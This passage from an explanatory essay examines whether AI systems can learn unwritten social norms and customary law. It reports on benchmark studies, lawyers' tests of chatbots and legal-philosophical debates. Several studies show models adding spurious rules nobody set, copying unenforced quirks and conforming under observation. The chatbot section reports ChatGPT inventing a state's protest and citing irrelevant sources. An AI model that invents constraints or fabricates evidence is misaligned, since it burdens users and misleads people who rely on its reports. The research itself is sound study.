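| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

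When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The models also had different weaknesses. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of trials with queueing norms and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with norms about sharing seats and space.

The human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each norm, so it may overstate people's lead over the models. Li and colleagues reported it this way because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. Fifty people each tried two norms, drawn from 25 of the 50 norms, so about four people tried each one. If four people each have a 41% chance of mastering a norm, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. This calculation simplifies the scoring, but it shows that the 88% figure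 is compatible with the average person doing worse than Opus 5.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that they kept breaking norms and getting sanctioned, but their guesses improved little. Their guesses improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

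In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may come within six squares of a character from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves and none received a red X. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so lawyers' reasons for distrusting silence don't apply, and a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the guess. The model made no use of this evidence and gave up the guess only when it was itself penalized for something else it had not expected.

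Part of this may be due to how the researchers presented the evidence. According to their description of the prompts, the newcomer reads about its own sanctions in text but sees other characters' sanctions as red crosses in a picture. Its record of recent steps also includes its own sanctions. A model that reads text better than pictures would then learn more from its own mistakes than from others', even if it could reason about both equally well.

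Models also invented rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort every rule in the models' final guesses, and it classed 43% of those from Opus 5, the most successful model, as spurious, meaning that the true norm neither contained nor implied them. For a norm about a bent queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly, then added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. Such additions barely affect the success rate, since a newcomer can avoid a harmless patch of floor and still finish its errands. They would probably be more noticeable to people who had to live with such a machine.

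The researchers trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Practice in choosing permitted actions and judging other characters' moves raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, but its guesses still hardly changed in response to what others did.

### Copying the regulars

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can separate a rule from the habits around it. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other AI systems in debating hard exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if Gemma's message followed their rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 possible rules included adding a check mark, ending with the invented word "klomble", and writing "drendal" instead of "and".

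Remembering past debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when it ran on one of Anthropic's larger Claude models. The researchers therefore gave it a helper, a second model that studied the debates and edited the newcomer's messages. Messages followed the rule about 69% of the time when the helper was Gemma 4 31B, and about 35% of the time when it was GPT-5 Nano or Qwen3 8B. Rules that required a small addition, such as a symbol, were the easiest, while those that required using a word an exact number of times were much harder.

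The researchers then gave individual regulars quirks that nobody enforced. In one debate, the only rule was to include a lightning bolt. The helper identified that rule, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Helpers that followed the true rule more often also tended to copy more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule.

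Copying a quirk may be sensible when it has no downside. A newcomer that sees even a 10% chance that the star is required loses nothing by adding one, and may lose the whole conversation by leaving it out. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words, so that copying a long quirk left fewer words for everything else. They gave the regulars quirks such as opening with a sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that knew which behavior was enforced could follow the rule and leave out the sonnet.

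Instead, nearly every version became much worse at both the exam questions and the rule. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, both scores fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that, unlike the preschoolers, the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. That is plausible, but they infer it mainly from the fall in performance. The longer messages may also have made the true rule harder to find.

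### Do the models only imitate?

Li and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had never failed and gave all the other characters an extra habit that no one enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door.

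The two studies tested very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any of the helpers in the debates, and small open models almost never succeeded in NormGym. The evidence also differed. A red X appears at the moment of the violation, but "No response." doesn't show which part of a message was wrong. One kind of helper was also told to make messages "consistent with the communication patterns" in past debates, which is close to telling it to copy. Helpers designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat less.

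The debates and NormGym also counted different things. In the debates, any copied quirk counted as over-imitation, though a word like "side" could turn up by chance. In NormGym, a newcomer that copied the pauses could still score a success if it finished in time and followed the norm. The model had also already mastered the eight norms tested, so the results show little about the norms it found difficult.

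The results suggest that the stronger models infer some rules but also add requirements that don't exist. The rules Opus 5 invented fit this explanation better than the idea that models only imitate. Someone would have to repeat the costly test with stronger models to be sure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, which may do better.

Neither study tested a rule that most members break, so even a perfect score would not solve the problem of the speeding drivers. Most members of both communities obey the rule, and a model in NormGym could do fairly well by following the majority and watching for red crosses.

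Models may also follow a group when there is no rule. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a preference for one fruit and told it that other voters preferred the other. Four of the models switched more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. Five did so when told that the vote would also affect how others evaluated them. A machine that learned from these votes might mistake conformity for a rule about which fruit to display.

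### What is right, what people do, and what the model would do

Language models have much more information about ordinary human norms than about zigzag queues, so they might separate rules from habits better in ordinary situations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on stories about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. For each story, the researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

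The models nearly always answered that reporting is right and that they would do it. But they predicted that people report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit is a friend or relative. In one story, a witness discovers a best friend burgling a house. The model o3-mini answered that it is right to report the friend, but that people don't, out of loyalty.

So a model can separate its judgment of what people do from its judgment of what is right, at least for familiar conduct and when asked about each separately. The study doesn't establish that the predictions are accurate. The researchers found that they agreed closely with four people's judgments on 80 stories, but those people had judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people report it. The researchers also asked only what is right, not what is required. And the model's statement about what it would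 do doesn't establish how it would act.

The study describes a risk in how closely the models' own choices followed their judgments of what is right. Advice that ignores loyalty may be of little use to someone who has caught her brother stealing, and in some cultures loyalty to family is itself a duty.

The usual and the ideal are harder to tell apart in answers to questions that don't ask for each separately. *A theory of response sampling in LLMs*, by Sivaprasad, Kaushik and others (2025), argues that a model's choice of an example depends partly on what is typical and partly on what is ideal. Suppose drivers on a road average 36 mph and the ideal is 30. A model asked for a typical speed might answer 33, which describes neither what drivers do nor what they hold binding. This is a particular danger for researchers who use language models in place of human survey participants, because they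 can't tell from the answer how much the average and the ideal each contributed.

### When a model reads "should"

Hart treated words like "ought" and "must" as signs that people accept a rule. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that language models rely on such words far too heavily. They took sentences about everyday situations that carry no obligation, and others from a collection about duties. They then added words such as "must" or "should" and asked people and models to judge whether each sentence expressed an obligation. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the average scores were:

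| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, without "must" or "should" | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, with them | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About duties, without them | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties, with them | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The words influenced people too, but they almost completely determined GPT-4o's answers. That is a problem because people use "should" for many things besides duties. For example, Park and colleagues quote a sentence from a training dataset that says a picnic list should include items such as sandwiches, but a guest who brings something else doesn't wrong the others.

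The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. In some versions the researchers asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about obligation and permission, and a linguist might reasonably say yes to any sentence containing "must". But the effect remained when they asked whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases. Giving models worked examples with the reasoning behind them reduced the effect.

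The third row of the table matters more for unwritten rules. People detected a fair amount of obligation in sentences about duties that contained no telltale word such as "must", but GPT-4o detected almost none. Neighbors who consider a speed limit binding often only shake their heads at a speeding car. A model that relies on the word "must" would miss that signal, and would mistake a friend's "you must try the soup" for a duty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may rely less on single words.

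### Can a chatbot find customary law?

International lawyers asked ChatGPT and Meta AI to apply the two-element legal test for custom to rules the lawyers knew well. ChatGPT defined custom correctly and distinguished acceptance as law from convenience, habit and courtesy.

Both chatbots also did well on the status of particular rules. They treated the ban on torture as custom, and rejected claims that custom prohibits the death penalty or allows a territorial sea of 15 miles. The lawyers pressed ChatGPT on how the torture ban could survive when some states use aggressive interrogation. It answered that public condemnation counts for more than what states do in private, and that a rule can persist despite some violations. This is roughly the reasoning in the *Nicaragua* judgment.

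ChatGPT declined to name a fixed number of states that would make abolition of the death penalty a custom. It then suggested that 75% to 80% of states would strengthen the case, if they came from every region and clearly accepted abolition as a legal duty. Lawyers use no such threshold, though they might find this one reasonable.

When the lawyers asked for evidence, ChatGPT listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to 200 miles of sea. The sources it gave showed only that Australia claims 12 miles for itself, and when questioned, it answered that it had no evidence of an objection. Inventing a protest is a serious error because lawyers rely heavily on protests.

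ChatGPT made a similar mistake about the rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups and others that it controls. It reported that ten countries, mostly in Africa and Asia, supported the rule, and cited a single document for all of them. The document was a set of guidelines on the equal treatment of gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which mentioned a state's "effective control" over its agents once. When asked for better evidence, ChatGPT cited a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council whose record did not cover the subject.

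In a subtler error, ChatGPT cited two cases as evidence that China's highest court enforces the ban on torture. The court had overturned convictions based on forced confessions, but the lawyers found that it may have acted mainly because somebody else had confessed to the crimes. If so, the judgments are weak evidence that the court felt bound by a rule against torture, just as the abstentions in the *Lotus* case were weak evidence that states felt bound to abstain.

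The lawyers also asked ChatGPT how it reached its conclusions. It first described the textbook method, but in a separate chat it answered that it predicts likely words and does not weigh evidence of practice or acceptance. Neither answer is reliable evidence of how it works, since it produces both in the same way as its other answers. The false citations are more informative, because they suggest that ChatGPT had learned which rules lawyers generally accept but could not reliably show what individual states had done or said.

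That makes the chatbots least useful where the answer is uncertain. A student can look up whether torture is illegal, but a lawyer working on a disputed rule needs the evidence itself, including evidence from states whose practice courts rarely examine. The chatbots can help with the search. In less than 40 minutes, the lawyers collected over 40 pages of material, some of it from sources that specialists might have overlooked. They recommend checking this material before using it, as a professor would check a student researcher's work. Newer models than the ones they tested may cite sources more accurately, but someone still has to read the sources to find out.

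The lawyers worry more that people will stop checking. Judges already assert customs more often than they prove them, and a confident answer from a chatbot would make it easier to skip the proof. Governments could then try to influence the answers by filling the internet with statements of the law as they would like it to be. Each statement might count many times in a chatbot's training, once for itself and again for every article that repeated it.

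## What if people hold the wrong things binding?

Lawyers can uphold the ban on torture despite widespread torture because governments deny or excuse what they do. This method fails when people do wrong openly and see nothing to excuse. For centuries, European governments treated the trade in enslaved Africans as an ordinary business that any nation had a right to conduct. A machine that learned from those governments which acts were breaches would not have counted the trade as one, and more data from them would only have increased its confidence in that error.

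### A trade that states accepted

In March 1820, privateers commissioned by the Uruguayan revolutionary José Artigas seized a Spanish ship, the *Antelope*, off the coast of Africa. They had also raided an American ship and several Portuguese ones, and they put about 280 captive Africans aboard the *Antelope*. An American government ship caught the *Antelope* off Florida and took it to Savannah, where the vice consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed most of the captives as property.

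The case reached the US Supreme Court in 1825. In *The Antelope*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, because everyone has a natural right to the fruits of their own labor. But he wrote that a jurist, unlike a moralist, must look to usage, national acts and general assent. Europe and America had carried on the trade for nearly two centuries "without opposition, and without censure", and each nation had claimed the right to trade and allowed it to the others. Marshall concluded that the law of nations permitted the trade.

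His reasoning resembles the modern test for custom, since he looked for both a general practice and its acceptance. The signs that help lawyers recognize torture as a breach, namely excuses, secrecy and protest, would not have changed the result. In 1750, governments openly claimed a right to trade in slaves and chartered companies to do it, and other governments rarely protested.

Marshall wrote that the accepted law also required the courts to restore any foreign slave ship that an American warship captured in peacetime. A machine that had learned perfectly what states held binding would have helped return captives to the people who claimed to own them.

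By 1825, Britain and the United States had outlawed their own slave trades, and Marshall observed that even governments that tolerated the trade almost disavowed it. A machine that looked for such embarrassment might have detected weakening acceptance. Marshall didn't think this was enough, because he thought a nation could lose a right shared by all nations only by consenting to give it up. Under the modern test, which doesn't require unanimity, a ban might have become law sooner, but still only after many governments had changed their minds.

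Another Supreme Court justice, Joseph Story, had reached the opposite conclusion in 1822, when he heard a lower-court case about a slave ship under a French flag. *International Norms and Politics in the Marshall Court’s Slave Trade Cases*, a Harvard Law Review note, recounts that Story derived the law of nations first from general principles of right and justice, though he also cited European treaties and conferences that condemned the trade. Neither judge's ruling matched his theory. Story gave the ship to the French king. Marshall's court cut the number of captives awarded to Spain from 166 to 93, and rejected Portugal's claim to another 130 because no owner had come forward.

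### Does a record of norms escape the objection?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that observation alone cannot teach a machine what is right. A valid argument can't reach a conclusion about what anyone ought to do from premises that only describe the world. Many philosophers call the attempt to do so the naturalistic fallacy. For example, the fact that few people tell the truth doesn't make lying ethical.

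Kim, Donaldson and Hooker had already distinguished two kinds of alignment in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates human activity that bears on values, including choices, survey answers and moral language. In anchored alignment, designers tie the machine's behavior to values that matter for their own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine might be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

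One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because those pedestrians behaved well. They write that on a crowded New York street, the same method would create a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people.

A wheelchair that learned what people hold binding might do better than one that learned from what they do, since people who jostle others often object when someone jostles them. But the logical objection applies to a record of people's convictions as well as to a record of their conduct, because both are descriptive. Kim and colleagues class "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement, along with "The grass is green". "Most drivers hold a limit of 30 binding" is descriptive too.

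Recording what people hold binding involves no fallacy. A machine that reported in 1750 that states accepted the slave trade as lawful would have been right. The mistake would be to make the machine act on that report without a further premise about what it should do.

A designer could supply a premise such as "machines ought to follow the rules that people around them hold binding". Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values. They grant that this premise makes the argument valid, but reply that most people cheat a little and that people don't want to share all the values they observe in others. Both replies are weaker against a machine that learns norms, because people who cheat often know that they are cheating.

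Their 2021 paper raises the more general difficulty that the designer still has to justify the premise. This is easy for a bus queue, since other people rely on the queue and joining the end of it does no harm. But "people here hold it binding" is a terrible reason for a naval captain to return captives to a slave trader. The premise needs exceptions for serious wrongs, and a record of what people accept can't show which accepted rules are seriously wrong.

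### Combining principles with observation

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical principles set the tests and observation shows whether an action passes them. They apply three tests to an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it.

The first is generalization. The agent must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way and the reasons would still hold. In symbols:

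◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the action. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails. Whether shops would do that is a factual question that a machine could answer by asking shopkeepers.

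The second test requires an action to produce at least as much total welfare as any available alternative that passes the other tests. The third forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.

In this method, what people accept is a fact to take into account. Kim and colleagues point out that in some countries drivers pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. A self-driving car needs to know the local norm, but where pulling out is wrong, it is wrong because it endangers others, and popular disapproval is only evidence of that danger.

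On the road with the 30 mph limit, a driver might do 36 to arrive sooner. Her plan seems to pass the generalization test, since 80% of drivers already speed and still save time. The other two tests depend largely on how the extra speed affects pedestrians. The hybrid might therefore allow 36 or require 20 outside the school, regardless of what drivers hold binding. It is at least meant to determine how they ought to drive, unlike a record of speeds or rebukes.

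It would also condemn the slave trade. Kim and colleagues call enslavement an extreme violation of autonomy because it interferes with so many of a person's plans. The generalization test gives a less clear result, since all the main maritime powers traded slaves for generations and the trade remained profitable. The autonomy test clearly condemns the trade, but only if the designer counts the captives as people with plans of their own. Slave traders treated them as cargo, and a designer in 1750 who agreed would have built the same wrong into the principles.

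Kim and colleagues say explicitly that they are not defending their three principles, all of which philosophers dispute. They also don't think designers could settle the matter by copying professional ethicists, whose intuitions have proved as vulnerable to bias as other people's. The hybrid's advantage is that its principles are written down, which makes them much easier to find and challenge than moral assumptions hidden in a million demonstrations.

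### Rules that states may not set aside

International law offers a partial answer to the problem of accepted wrongs. Two states can ordinarily agree to depart from a customary rule in their dealings with each other, but not if the rule is a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). The International Law Commission (2022) defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes as allowing no departure. Only a later norm of the same rank can change it.

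The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, which it calls incomplete, includes the prohibitions of slavery, genocide, torture and apartheid. If two governments agreed to reopen the slave trade, their treaty would be void even if both sincerely thought the trade lawful. A state also could not escape the ban by persistently objecting to it, because the Commission concludes that the exemption for persistent objectors does not apply to peremptory norms.

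A machine could use a similar safeguard by giving priority to a few norms that people accept almost everywhere. Suppose everyone in one workshop, including the apprentices, accepts that the master may beat the apprentices. A machine that learned only from that workshop would treat the beatings as permitted, but one with the safeguard could treat them as wrong.

But peremptory norms also rest on acceptance, and they require more of it than ordinary custom does. States must accept both that the rule is law and that nobody may set it aside. Such a norm prevents a few governments from legalizing a wrong between themselves. It would not have helped the captives on the *Antelope*, because states did not yet accept even an ordinary rule against the slave trade. Some scholars would instead base peremptory norms on natural law. A lawyer could then condemn a wrong that every state accepts, but would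 have to justify the moral principle, as Story did.

### Whose acceptance counts?

The jurist Marshall describes consults only the part of the world he belongs to, which for Marshall meant Europe and America. Marshall wrote that Africans still enslaved prisoners of war. He asked whether nations that had given up this practice could buy its victims, but he treated that as a question for moralists.

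Enslaved people had no part in the assent he described. They had rebelled on ships and plantations throughout the two centuries in which he found no opposition, but their rebellions did not count as protest by a state. People who had freed themselves from slavery founded Haiti in 1804, and Haiti could have protested as a state, but the United States did not recognize it until 1862.

Many older customs have a similar history. European powers shaped them while ruling much of the world, and a former colony could not exempt itself from a rule that had become binding before its independence. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so a rule can now have much broader acceptance. But a new state's compliance with an inherited rule doesn't show that it would have agreed to the rule at the start.

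The International Law Commission has tried to make acceptance more representative. An early draft of its work on peremptory norms required acceptance by a large majority of states, and the final version requires a very large and representative majority. Only states count toward that majority. The attitudes of others can provide context but cannot amount to acceptance by themselves. Under this rule, the views of an association of formerly enslaved people could help a lawyer interpret what governments thought, but the association's own rejection of slavery would not count toward the majority.

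The International Law Commission points out that "specially affected" does not mean powerful, which guards against one kind of bias. But the category could still have favored the wrongdoers in the slave trade. The states most involved in the trade were those whose ships carried the captives and whose colonies bought them. The people it affected most had no government that European courts would listen to.

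The designer of a machine that learns norms has to make the same kind of choice. If the machine learns the norms of a road only from drivers, the children who walk to school there have no influence on what it learns. The designer can include the children, and probably should, but the reason for including them is moral and can't come from data on the drivers.

### Norms that most people privately reject

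A norm can also appear to have more support than it has. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others support it. They follow it in public, and may even rebuke people who don't, which strengthens the others' false belief.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that young married men in Saudi Arabia underestimated other men's support for women working outside the home. Husbands there typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. The study brought together 500 men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Each man stated privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in his group had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. While 87% agreed, the average guess was only 63%.

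The researchers then told a random half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among those who had not learned the true figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Three to five months later, the researchers asked what the wives had done:

| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
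|---|---|---|
| Husband signed wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife later had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |

The share of wives employed outside the home did not rise significantly. But many of the men gave up a gift card to choose the job service, which is fairly good evidence that they meant what they had said.

A machine that observed only public life in Riyadh would probably have concluded that most men opposed women working. Paying people to predict one another's answers, as Krupka and Weber did, would have reinforced the error, because the men's predictions were wrong. The men did hold what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, but these were mistaken. The machine would have to ask people what they think in private and what they believe others think, and record the two answers separately.

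It is less clear what the machine should do with a norm like this. A woman who ignores it may face disapproval even from neighbors who privately agree with her. A machine advising her should mention that risk, but it shouldn't tell her that most men oppose her working. Telling people the true figure can also weaken norms worth keeping. If most drivers privately thought the limit outside a school was silly, publishing that fact might lead more of them to break it.

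Privately questioning the governments and merchants who ran the slave trade would not have exposed it in the same way. Many of them sincerely thought it lawful, and those who had doubts still defended their right to it.

### Enacted law as the target

A machine could avoid much of this inference by reading the law. On the road with the 30 mph limit, a system with access to the statute book could look up the limit. Several legal scholars have recently proposed aligning AI systems with enacted law and legal reasoning.

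Kolt and colleagues argue mainly that law is legitimate because democratic lawmakers are accountable to the public. They add that law has procedures for settling conflicts between values, and that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. When a legislature amends a law, the standard for the machine changes with it.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests a way to avoid learning the wrong norm from drivers who speed. Because people don't always act ethically, he writes, watching them isn't enough to learn what is ethical, but one can arguably learn what is legal by watching judges. Inverse reinforcement learning could therefore use judicial decisions as its demonstrations. A judge who speeds to work may still fine speeders in court. But Marshall was also a judge, and a machine trained on his opinion would have learned to restore slave ships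 to their owners.

Boeglin anticipates the objection that law is flawed. He replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, and that it is unclear why AI should follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. He also argues that alternative moral theories have less claim to legitimacy. This is a good reply when people disagree about something like tax rates, because a company that builds its own views into a popular machine imposes them on millions of users.

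The reply is weaker when the law prevents the people it harms from changing it. Kim and colleagues mention the Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 in the late 1830s to deny Black men the right to vote. The delegates followed a democratic procedure, and their decision left Black men unable to vote to reverse it.

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little power to change it. They also warn that a machine that picks which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law. One possible fallback is international human rights law, which today would rule out slavery even where a national law allowed it. But states made human rights law by treaty and custom, so it too depends on what states have accepted.

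Law also leaves much of life unregulated, which is why Kolt and colleagues treat it only as a minimum. Boeglin thinks these gaps matter less because most AI systems will act on someone's behalf. Where no law applies, a system could follow its user's ethical views or ask a person to decide. That works well when the user is considerate, but it gives little protection to people a selfish user can lawfully mistreat.

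Even where law applies, it may not determine the answer. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who look first to rules and then to precedents. When several answers fit both, judges choose by considerations such as justice or policy. Justices Story and Marshall faced the same two conflicting English precedents on the slave trade and chose differently. A machine that reasons like a judge would still need values for such cases, and Caputo asks whose values those should be.

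These scholars also don't want machines to obey every law to the letter. Boeglin wants them to focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. That standard might allow a machine to drive at 36 on a road without police. It also comes close to treating obligation as a prediction of penalties, an account that Hart rejected. Kolt and colleagues worry that a self-driving car that never broke a traffic law could disrupt practices the public accepts, such as speeding in a medical emergency. To handle such cases, a machine that has read the statute still has to learn which breaches people excuse.
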